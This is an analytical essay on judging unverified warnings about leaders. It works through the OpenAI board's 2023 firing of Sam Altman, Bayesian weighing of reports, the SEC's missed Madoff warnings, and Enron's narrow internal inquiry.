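| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who else could have confirmed or denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki |
| Altman misreported what OpenAI's lawyer thought about a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Jason Kwon, the lawyer |
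| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Amodei, by then at Anthropic |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between them |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, citing Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |

Four of the five claims came from Murati, so they did not corroborate one another. If she saw Altman unfairly, all four could be unfair. The screenshots gave her claims some support, but the directors had good reason to look for a second witness.

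Murati has since repeated the core of her complaint under oath. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her. After a very long pause, Murati answered "not always", according to a journalist's account of the testimony quoted by Futurism (2026). She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

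Her testimony makes it much less likely that Sutskever misunderstood or exaggerated what she had told him, but she may still have misread Altman's motives. TechCrunch describes the executives' complaints as being about a "conflict-averse management style", a milder reading of similar facts. Someone who hates conflict may tell each of two rivals what they want to hear without meaning to divide them. The two colleagues suffer either way, but the distinction matters to a board because a chief executive who avoids arguments might improve under clear instructions, while one who deliberately deceives people probably won't.

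One example that Sutskever's memo lists under "Pitting People Against Each Other" fits the milder reading, because it is a complaint about indecision. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever's overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

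In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he didn't know whether anyone had talked to them and had never discussed it with the other directors. He also didn't know of any director speaking to Peter Welinder, whom he had named as a witness. Sutskever himself hadn't spoken to Yoon, Kwon or Lightcap.

The directors may have made inquiries that Sutskever never heard about. Toner and McCauley both testified that senior leaders had expressed concerns, so the memo wasn't the board's only source of information. Each further conversation would have increased the chance that Altman found out, but the directors could have reduced that risk by contacting several witnesses on the same day, shortly before the vote. Even three or four short conversations would have given them a better idea of which claims would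 hold up if challenged.

### A rushed end to a long wait

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

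Altman had some reason to object to the paper. Sutskever, who was no ally of his by then, thought it was strange for a director to publish it and found it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever expressed support for the idea. Toner's complaint is about Altman's alleged lies, which are a separate matter.

The dispute gave the directors a reason to hurry. If Toner had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would probably have split three to three. Announcing an investigation, or giving Altman a written warning with a deadline for improvement, would have been fairer to him and easier to explain to the staff, but it would also have given him time to find the one vote he needed.

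The board fired Altman in a video call on November 17, 2023, and made Murati interim chief executive. It announced that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. Toner later testified that the grounds included a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to the board's oversight.

Few people outside the board found this explanation sufficient. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he "never got clarity" about what the lack of candor had been. He called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a report on the trial. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so Nadella had reason to dislike a surprise, but he was also one of the people whose support the board most needed.

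The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, but they threatened to resign en masse. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her testimony is only secondhand evidence that the calls took place. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, which made the threat to resign much easier to carry out.

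Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her view has some logic, because a charity whose stated purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity might rightly prefer no company to a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI wasn't in them.

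The board may have stayed silent because a full explanation would have exposed its sources. Most of the screenshots had come from Murati, and anyone who saw them could have guessed that. She was now running the company and in touch with Altman. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

The directors could still have told staff and investors about ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund. They knew about both firsthand, so giving these examples would have endangered nobody. Toner described both publicly in May 2024, six months too late to affect the outcome. The examples might not have persuaded employees who admired Altman, but without any, employees had little to weigh against the prospect of losing their jobs and the value of their shares.

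By the Tuesday after the firing, the board had agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted for his return and publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions". Of the four directors who had fired Altman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats and D'Angelo stayed. Toner said in December 2023 that the decision to fire Altman had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She also accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" meant to make her bring him back, according to Fortune (2023).

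Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. An employee with a safety concern now had fewer directors who were likely to understand it, and had seen directors replaced after they acted on complaints about Altman.

Sutskever has since said that the process was rushed, and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had considered the decision for at least a year, but spent almost all of that time waiting for the votes. The board spent very little time checking the claims or preparing an explanation that employees and Microsoft might accept.

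Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson in *The Economist*. They argued that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. The pressure was real, but the directors also made mistakes, so the episode is a poor test of whether a better-prepared board could have resisted that pressure.

### The talks with Anthropic

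Soon after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The Information reported that a deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, which he and his sister Daniela had left in 2020. The talks made people who already distrusted the board suspect that the directors had fired Altman to help a competitor. Toner had recently praised Anthropic in her paper, and her past association with Open Philanthropy linked her indirectly to the Amodeis.

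Sutskever and Toner disagree about the talks with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call that weekend, probably on Saturday, and that he didn't know which side had approached the other first. On a later call, Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal was soon dropped. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

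After the deposition became public, Toner wrote on social media that part of Sutskever's account was false. She said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had favored a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, which quotes her post, wrongly states that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger. He had said only that she told the board about it and, as he recalled, supported it most strongly.

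Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, but he was recalling other people's attitudes in a short conversation almost two years earlier. Toner is a better witness to her own views, though she has more reason to play down any support for the merger. McCauley, D'Angelo and any notes of the calls could help settle the question.

Even if Sutskever's account is entirely right, it offers little support for the theory that Anthropic was behind the firing. Sutskever wrote the memo that made the case for dismissing Altman, and in it he criticized Altman for being too soft on Amodei. He also opposed the merger. After Altman left, the board needed a new leader for a company whose staff were threatening to quit, so it had an obvious innocent reason to approach people who had once helped to run the company. The talks were still a serious mistake if the directors wanted employees to trust their motives,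 because Anthropic was the rival whose involvement looked worst.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity Musk had helped to fund. Altman's honesty with his board was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers had good reason to raise it, and the case produced far more sworn evidence about 2023 than had been published before. The court unsealed thousands of pages in January 2026, including partial depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27.

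Murati's testimony was the most useful addition, because outsiders had previously known much of her story only through Sutskever. Toner and McCauley repeated, under oath and in more detail, complaints that Toner had already made in interviews. All three women testified on video, so jurors couldn't see them respond to evidence presented later in the trial.

Sutskever testified in person for about an hour. He stood by his part in the firing and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence. Lawyers on both sides had reasons to question his neutrality. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). In his deposition, he said he still had a stake in the company and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal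 fees.

These ties make Sutskever's criticism of Altman more credible, because it could only hurt a company in which he had a fortune. His statements that helped OpenAI, such as his view that the process was rushed, call for a little more caution. But they also made him look careless, so he is less likely to have invented them.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

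Neither Altman nor his critics can therefore cite the verdict as a finding about his candor. Even a verdict on the merits might not have included one, because the claims concerned breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A jury could have decided whether OpenAI had kept its obligations to its donors without deciding whether Altman had misled its directors.

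## Judging a warning that cannot be checked at once

OpenAI's directors seem to have fired Sam Altman without checking several claims in Ilya Sutskever's memo with the people best placed to confirm them. Checking takes time, and it can alert the accused or expose the source. Directors, funders and regulators therefore have to judge many warnings before they can check them, and if they wrongly dismiss one, they may never check it.

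### How far one report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to use with odds. If 5 percent of chief executives commit serious misconduct, then one does for every 19 who don't, so the odds that a particular one is guilty start at 1 to 19. When a report arrives,

new odds = old odds × (chance of such a report if it is true ÷ chance of such a report if it is false)

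The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a director hears a report that is four times as likely to arrive if the chief executive is guilty. The odds of guilt rise to 4 to 19, which is a chance of 4 in 23, or about 17 percent.

Even when a report points clearly towards guilt, most such reports may concern innocent people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chief executives are guilty, and directors receive such reports on 40 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent. The directors will receive reports on 20 guilty people and 95 innocent ones.

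Each further report multiplies the odds by four again, but only if it is independent of the others:

| What the director has heard | Odds of misconduct | Chance of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| One report and two retellings of it | 4 to 19 | 17% |

The 5 percent and the ratio of four are both guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If a director starts at 1 percent, three independent reports raise the chance only to 39 percent. The arithmetic still helps expose mistakes that don't depend on the exact numbers, such as treating a first report as near proof or counting one story three times.

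### Three sources or one

If three people tell a director that the chief executive misled a customer, all three may have seen it happen, or two may be repeating what the third told them. The director can find out by asking each of them separately what they saw themselves, when they saw it and whom else they have told. Suppose one engineer was in the meeting with the customer, a second heard about it from the first, and a third read a message from the second. Their answers would show that only the first engineer witnessed it. The dates would show how the story spread, and knowing who else has heard it would help the director recognize the same story if someone new reports it later.

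A retelling can still add a little evidence. If a second engineer remembers hearing the story from the first on the day of the meeting, the first can't have invented it after a later quarrel. Two people who sat in the same meeting can confirm what the chief executive said, although they may have misunderstood it in the same way. Someone who saw a different incident may have thought nothing of it until they heard the rumor.

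Reports like these deserve some weight but less than the full ratio. If the second and third reports each multiply the odds by only 1.5, the chance rises to 32 percent instead of the 77 percent that the full ratio would give. The early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried probably belong in this middle group, since the people who gave them had seen Alameda Research from the inside but left in the same dispute. The questions are hardest to ask when the report is anonymous.

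### A reporter with a grudge

Suppose the person reporting the chief executive recently missed a promotion. Resentment might lead them to accuse an innocent chief executive 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.6 (40 ÷ 25), and the report raises the chance of misconduct from 5 percent to about 8 percent. Resentful people may also report real misconduct that a contented colleague would let pass. If this person would report it 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 2.4 and the chance is about 11 percent. The grudge makes the report weaker evidence, but the director should still be more worried than before receiving it.

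A reporter's grudge can result from the misconduct itself, since people tend to dislike a leader who has cheated them. A rival has a commercial reason to complain but may be one of the few outsiders who know enough about the business to spot a fraud. Motive matters most when a claim rests on the reporter's word, and much less when it rests on a calculation the recipient can repeat.

### When to check and when to dismiss

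A 17 percent chance of misconduct is alarming, but five out of six people in that position are innocent. Whether to act depends on the harm that each possible mistake would do. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

chance of guilt > harm of acting against an innocent person ÷ (that harm + harm of leaving a guilty person alone)

Suppose that leaving a guilty chief executive in place would do $20 million of harm, and dismissing an innocent one would do $30 million. Of that $30 million, $10 million is harm to the organization and $20 million is harm to the executive, who loses a career and may never recover their reputation. The board should dismiss only if the chance of guilt is above 60 percent (30 ÷ 50). If it ignored the harm to the accused, the threshold would fall to 33 percent (10 ÷ 30). After two independent reports, the chance is 46 percent, so the board would dismiss the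 chief executive if it ignored this harm but keep investigating if it counted it.

A quiet check is justified at a much lower chance of guilt. Suppose it costs $500,000, including the risk that word gets out and an innocent person falls under suspicion, and that it would find any misconduct 80 percent of the time. Finding it prevents the $20 million of harm, so the check saves an expected $16 million if the chief executive is guilty. It is worth making if the chance of guilt is above about 3 percent (0.5 ÷ 16).

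One report brings the chance to 17 percent, which easily justifies a check. With these invented numbers, the 5 percent chance that the director started with also justifies one, which is an argument for checking routinely, as companies do with financial audits, instead of waiting for a warning. Even at 77 percent, the board should usually check before it acts, because almost one in four people at that level is innocent. If waiting is dangerous, the board can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as requiring a second signature on payments.

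A check that finds nothing lowers the chance of misconduct from 17 percent to about 4 percent only if it would probably have found the misconduct. An inspection of the expense accounts provides almost no evidence about whether a leader falsified safety tests, so a director who is told "we looked into it" needs to ask what the inspectors examined. The SEC, the US securities regulator, repeatedly made the mistake of relying on checks that were unlikely to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud.

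### What Harry Markopolos told the SEC

Madoff owned a prestigious brokerage firm in New York and also managed money for clients, who believed he invested it in stocks and options. He was really running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008 and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

Harry Markopolos, who worked at the investment firm Rampart, sent the SEC an analysis of Madoff's returns in May 2000. He sent longer or revised versions in March 2001 and October 2005. The March 2001 version, released among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), opens with three possibilities. Madoff might be extremely talented or lucky, in which case Markopolos was "an idiot for wasting your time". The returns might be real but come from something other than the advertised strategy, or the whole fund might be a Ponzi scheme.

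The advertised strategy was to buy 30 to 35 large stocks that together moved much like the S&P 100, an index of big American companies. Madoff would then buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sell call options, which oblige the seller to pay if it rises above another. The puts limit losses and the calls limit gains. An investor who does this should still lose money in many of the months when the market falls. Markopolos knew this because Rampart had sold a similar product, which lost money in bad months. Madoff reported losses in 3 of 87 months, while the broader S&P 500 index fell in 26 of them. In August 1998, when that index fell by 14.58 percent, he reported a gain of 0.30 percent.

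Another of Markopolos's arguments needed only multiplication. A marketing document for the strategy stated that the calls sold and the puts bought each matched the dollar value of the stocks. Markopolos put the fund at between $3 billion and $7 billion, so it would have needed calls covering at least $3 billion. On May 2, 2000, investors held 102,745 calls on the S&P 100 at the Chicago exchange where these options traded. Each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75:

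102,745 × 100 × 776.75 ≈ $8 billion

The same calculation for the 122,731 puts gives $9.5 billion. Madoff would therefore have accounted for between 38 and 88 percent of all the calls in existence, and Markopolos thought Madoff would have needed still more to hedge as he described. Other traders would have noticed a customer that large and moved their prices against him.

This was strong evidence that the marketing document was false, but it didn't prove a Ponzi scheme. Madoff could in principle have bought options privately from banks, or made his money in some other way. Markopolos himself raised the possibility of front-running, in which a broker illegally trades ahead of a large customer order he knows is coming, to profit from the price change. He admitted that he had "no hard evidence of fraud" and put what he had heard from Madoff's investors in a separate part marked as hearsay. He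 asked only that the SEC visit Madoff's firm to check.

Markopolos later made the argument sound stronger than it was in 2000. According to the House Financial Services Committee's *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), he testified that a newspaper's options page showed that Madoff was several times the size of the entire market. That claim doesn't match his early figures, though it fits better with the $30 billion he thought the fund had reached by 2005.

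### The check that would have settled it

Markopolos and Madoff's clients could not look up which shares Madoff really held, but the SEC could. The Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for the US stock market, tracks how many shares each brokerage firm has on deposit, so an examiner could have compared its records with the statements Madoff sent to clients.

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, hired FTI Consulting to do this. The results appear in his office's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). On January 26, 2005, Madoff's firm had 90,200 shares of 14 large companies on deposit. The confirmations it had sent to one client, the fund Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares of the same companies, almost 400 times as many. Any shares Madoff held for other clients should have been on deposit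 too.

Kotz told senators that a single phone call or letter would have exposed Madoff. FTI's consultants were slightly more careful, writing that the discrepancy would probably have led to the fraud's discovery "with further inquiry". Madoff's excuse to examiners was that he traded in Europe before the US markets opened. FTI thought this implausible, since hardly anyone trades large amounts of American stock at that hour. FTI couldn't complete the same comparison for options because the data were incomplete, so the shares are better evidence of the fraud than the options that first made Markopolos suspicious.

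SEC staff came close to making the check several times. In December 2003, examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking the brokerage industry's own regulator, the NASD, for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz pointed out in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010) that there would have been very little to review, since Madoff wasn't making the trades. In 2005 Barclays, a bank that Madoff had named as handling his trades, told the SEC that his account there showed no recent activity, but nobody followed up. Investigators also learned from the NASD that Madoff held no options on a certain date, and took no further action.

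Madoff expected his clients' supposed trades to fail the clearing-house check and was "astonished" that the SEC didn't run it, according to Kotz's findings, excerpted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

FTI suggests that the Washington examiners may have avoided calling Madoff's clients for fear of disrupting his business. That worry is reasonable when a man might be innocent, because clients who hear from a regulator may take their money out. But a request to the Depository Trust Company would not have alarmed any clients. It would have done almost no harm to Madoff if he were honest, so even a very small chance of fraud was enough to justify it.

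### How the SEC talked itself out of the warning

Markopolos told the House committee that the SEC was afraid of Madoff. Kotz's investigation offers little evidence of a deliberate cover-up. It found no evidence that senior officials had interfered with the staff's work, according to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs. The staff looked at Madoff several times and persuaded themselves that he was probably honest.

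Many of them lacked the knowledge to follow the argument. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reported that one examination team consisted entirely of attorneys who had little experience of trading in stocks and options. The SEC's Boston office had people who understood the argument, including Ed Manion, who had spent 25 years in trading and portfolio management. Boston wanted an investigation but passed the case to New York, where Madoff worked, which took it away from the people who understood it. Markopolos blames rivalry between the two offices for what happened next, but the transfer went smoothly. Kotz found that Boston's head had written directly to New York's to stress how serious the complaint was, and that Boston later made sure somebody had the case.

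The Washington examiners limited their work to front-running because that was what their group knew about. New York's examiners also concentrated on front-running, along with a related way of favoring some clients over others. Ruling out front-running then falsely reassured officials about a Ponzi scheme too, which did more damage than simply missing the fraud. It should have made them more suspicious of a Ponzi scheme, because it removed one of the other explanations for the returns. If an official had thought there was a 20 percent chance of a Ponzi scheme, a 20 percent chance of front-running and a 60 percent chance that Madoff was honest, ruling out front-running should have raised the chance of a Ponzi scheme to 25 percent (20 ÷ 80).

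Emails between SEC staff in November 2005 show this happening. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, Lamore (2005) wrote that these were "basically the same allegations we have heard before". He had worked on that year's examination and believed that what he had learned there refuted most of them. He admitted that the words "Ponzi scheme" had spooked him at first, but he felt much better after reading the analysis. In *Madoff Investment Securities*, Sollazzo (2005) also recognized issues that the SEC had already investigated, though he advised his colleague to talk to the examiners before going further. The SEC had heard the Ponzi allegation before but had not tested it. According to sworn testimony released by the SEC, a member of the team that took up the complaint learned from Lamore that his examination had focused on front-running.

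Lamore also dismissed Markopolos as someone on a "fishing expedition" who wanted to make money by uncovering a fraud. Markopolos did hope for a reward. He had written in 2001 that he deserved one if it existed, and in 2005 he added wording to his complaint in case he qualified. But the SEC's reward program at the time covered insider trading, which might include front-running, but not Ponzi schemes. Markopolos had called a Ponzi scheme highly likely and front-running unlikely. As Kotz told the Senate committee, if greed had shaped his analysis, he would have argued for front-running. Markopolos had explained the rule in the covering email that Lamore was discussing.

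Markopolos worked for a competitor of Madoff's whose marketing staff kept asking for a similar product, and he wrote that he wanted to prove Madoff a fraud so that he could stop hearing about it. He also offered to join SEC auditors in disguise and under a new identity. An official might reasonably have wondered about his judgement, but any official could have looked up the number of options in Chicago without relying on it.

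Madoff, on the other hand, was the kind of person officials were used to trusting. He and his brother had held senior posts in industry associations, and he told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. He sat with them for hours, told stories, and became aggressive when they asked for documents he didn't want to provide. Their superiors gave them little support. When he said that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", the examiners recorded the changes but did not resolve them.

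A good reputation is a legitimate reason to start with a lower estimate of the chance of fraud. An official who put that chance at 1 percent for Madoff should have raised it to about 4 percent after one report with a likelihood ratio of four. That is far too low to justify punishing anyone, but high enough to justify the quiet check in the earlier example. Madoff's standing should have affected only the starting estimate, and officials who also used it to excuse each contradiction were counting it repeatedly.

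### Adding up the complaints

Kotz counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, and two articles in 2001 that questioned Madoff's results. "Nobody kind of counted it up", he told the senators. The Washington and New York offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told the New York team that Washington had already asked for the same information.

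At least two of the eight items were not independent of each other. Kotz's tally counts Markopolos's submissions as one complaint, but one of the articles also drew on his work. Michael Ocrant, who wrote it for the trade publication *MAR/Hedge*, was part of a small group that investigated Madoff with Markopolos. Markopolos had emailed the SEC two months before the article appeared to say that *MAR/Hedge* journalists were using his material, so an official who had the email could have known that the article added little to his complaint.

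Other warnings did add evidence. In 2003 a hedge fund manager sent the SEC concerns based on the fund's own investigations of Madoff in 1998 and 2003. In 2004 SEC examiners inspecting another investment firm came across internal emails in which its staff explained, step by step, why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. The emails are especially good evidence because the staff weren't writing for the SEC and had no reward to hope for. Their firm also had money with Madoff, so they had reason to want his returns to be real.

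These three sources had reached similar conclusions, but they all relied partly on the small size of the options market. If Madoff had found a way to trade options privately, all three might have been wrong for the same reason. The firm in the 2004 emails also had a different kind of evidence, because its staff had studied the prices Madoff claimed to have traded at and found them highly unusual. An official who compared all three reports should have been much more worried than after reading any one of them, though not quite as worried as if they had been fully independent.

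In practice the SEC started over with each warning. It took more than six months to begin an examination after the hedge fund manager's complaint and eight months after the 2004 emails. The Washington examination stopped when managers moved its staff to another project, and it never resumed. In March 2008 the SEC received a further tip alleging that Madoff kept two sets of records. In April Markopolos emailed the SEC again, noting that Boston had already forwarded his case to New York three times. *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos, 2009) preserves the email. By Markopolos's estimates, the fraud grew from at most $7 billion to $50 billion between his first submission and Madoff's confession.

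Hindsight makes the case look easier than it was. Varma, in *Madoff, Markopolos and the SEC*, called Markopolos's submission extremely persuasive, but he is a finance professor and was writing after the confession. The SEC receives a huge number of tips, and many successful investors must attract complaints from jealous rivals. The Boston office's judgement is better evidence that a competent reader could have recognized the warning at the time. FTI's main remedy also works without hindsight. It recommended that whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud, examiners be required to verify a sample of trades or balances with an independent third party, whatever they think of the accuser or the accused. The SEC's examinations office agreed.

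## Who investigates, and what becomes of the findings

A company that receives a warning about its own leaders usually hires a law firm to check it, and the firm looks only where its client allows. By contrast, SEC examiners could have obtained Bernard Madoff's trading records from other institutions without his help. What a law firm can find depends largely on who hires it, what questions it may ask, whom it interviews, whether it writes a report, and who reads the result. The client makes most of these choices before the first interview, when few outsiders know about the inquiry.

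### Enron hires its own lawyers

Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships known as LJM that did business with Enron. In their best-known deals, four entities called Raptors agreed to cover Enron's losses on some of its investments. But only Enron had a substantial stake in the Raptors, so it was in effect insuring itself while keeping the losses out of its reported earnings.

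Sherron Watkins, an accountant on Fastow's staff, wrote anonymously to Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001 that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She then gave her name and, on August 22, spent about an hour explaining her concerns to Lay. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) recounts that Lay found the letter alarming and believed she had no ulterior motive. He promised to investigate.

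Lay and Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the Raptors and other LJM deals. They saw that this earlier work was a drawback, and Watkins also pointed it out to Lay. But they thought a firm that knew the deals could work faster, and they wanted only a preliminary inquiry to decide whether Enron needed a full one by independent lawyers and accountants. A preliminary inquiry can save time and money if the investigators are free to recommend a full one, but Vinson & Elkins could not do so without inviting outsiders to examine deals on which it had advised.

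Derrick and the firm also agreed that the firm would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or analyze every deal in detail, according to the firm's letter to Derrick (reprinted in Baird and Picker, *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*, 2002). Watkins's main complaint, however, was about the accounting. Andersen had its own reasons to defend its advice, having billed Enron $5.7 million for work on LJM and another partnership, on top of its audit fees.

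The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners, and then Watkins, but no former employees. Nobody they interviewed could name a deal that had hurt Enron, which the law firm treated as reassuring. But as Powers and colleagues noted, most of these people had a large personal or professional stake in the answer.

One of Watkins's claims shows how the restriction on accounting limited the investigation. She had heard that LJM received a cash fee that repaid everything it had put into the Raptors. If so, Enron's accounts were probably wrong, because the rules let a company treat such a vehicle as separate only if an independent owner kept money at risk in it throughout. Fastow and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, replied that LJM's fees were at most $1 million a year, but added that an early trade in each Raptor had paid LJM at least what it had invested.

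Watkins seems to have been wrong about the fee but right that LJM had got its money back. An independent accountant would have wanted to know whether LJM still had anything at risk. Andersen said it was comfortable with the arrangement, and the lawyers, who had agreed not to question Andersen's advice, did not pursue the question. In their letter they stressed that Watkins had no firsthand knowledge and was repeating rumors. That was true, but a secondhand report can point to a real problem even when some details are wrong.

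Vinson & Elkins briefed Lay and Derrick on September 21, 2001, and the board's audit committee in early October, then reported in writing on October 15. The firm expected bad publicity and lawsuits, but concluded that the facts did not warrant a "further widespread investigation by independent counsel and auditors." On October 16, Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected to one of Fastow's partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December.

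### What a second inquiry found

On October 28 Enron's board set up a special committee of three directors, led by William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school. The committee hired another law firm, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, and took advice from accountants. It had no power to compel anyone outside Enron to help, and Fastow declined to answer most or all of its questions. The committee still found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

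In February 2002 the committee concluded that the result of the first inquiry was "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". The committee had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the deals in detail and discussing them with accountants, both of which Enron and Vinson & Elkins had ruled out for the first inquiry.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a director who had read Watkins's letter thought there was a 50 percent chance of serious accounting fraud. Suppose also that an inquiry like Vinson & Elkins' would find no need for further investigation 95 percent of the time if the accounts were sound and 90 percent of the time if they were fraudulent. That finding should then lower the director's estimate only to about 49 percent. If independent accountants would clear sound accounts just as often but miss the fraud only 20 percent of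 the time, the same finding from them should lower the estimate to about 17 percent.

The lawyers have defended their work. Max Hendrick, one of the partners who carried it out, testified at the 2006 criminal trial of Lay and former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and the footnotes to Enron's accounts, according to AP's *Outside law firm probed complaints*. The firm had also been open with Enron about the limits of its work. The Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reported that James Greenwood, who chaired a House subcommittee on the affair, wondered whether the firm had been "either unable or unwilling or not directed to discover" what Powers found. The agreed scope makes "not directed" the easiest explanation to document, but Vinson & Elkins could have refused the job on those terms.

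A better inquiry probably wouldn't have saved Enron. The Powers committee took about three months, so an equally thorough investigation that began on the day Watkins met Lay would have ended in late November 2001, days before the bankruptcy. Her warning also came too late to prevent most of the damage, because by then Enron only had to wind up the Raptor deals. Still, the directors could have learned the truth sooner from an independent inquiry.

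### WilmerHale and the firing of Sam Altman

In December 2023, OpenAI hired WilmerHale, the successor to the law firm that advised the Powers committee, to investigate the firing of Sam Altman. The departing directors had made an inquiry a condition of giving up their seats. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, made up the committee that ran the inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale.

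Taylor and Summers were much better placed to commission an inquiry than Lay and Derrick, because they had not taken part in the events under investigation. Ilya Sutskever, who had compiled the case against Altman, testified in 2025 that he had no reason to doubt their independence. His answer carries some weight because he was the person most likely to be disappointed by the inquiry. But when asked whether he had reason to question the integrity of the investigation itself, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

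The committee was under pressure even if neither man had any loyalty to Altman. If WilmerHale had found that Altman had repeatedly lied to the board, the two men would have had to keep him anyway or risk another staff revolt.

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hurriedly and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

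This summary leaves open whether the old board was right about Altman, though it is easy to read as clearing him. A board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it to. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That confirms why the directors acted, but not whether their accusation was true. The firm found that worries about product safety had not motivated the firing, which doesn't establish whether OpenAI had skipped safety reviews. The summary describes no specific incidents, so it doesn't explain what destroyed the directors' trust.

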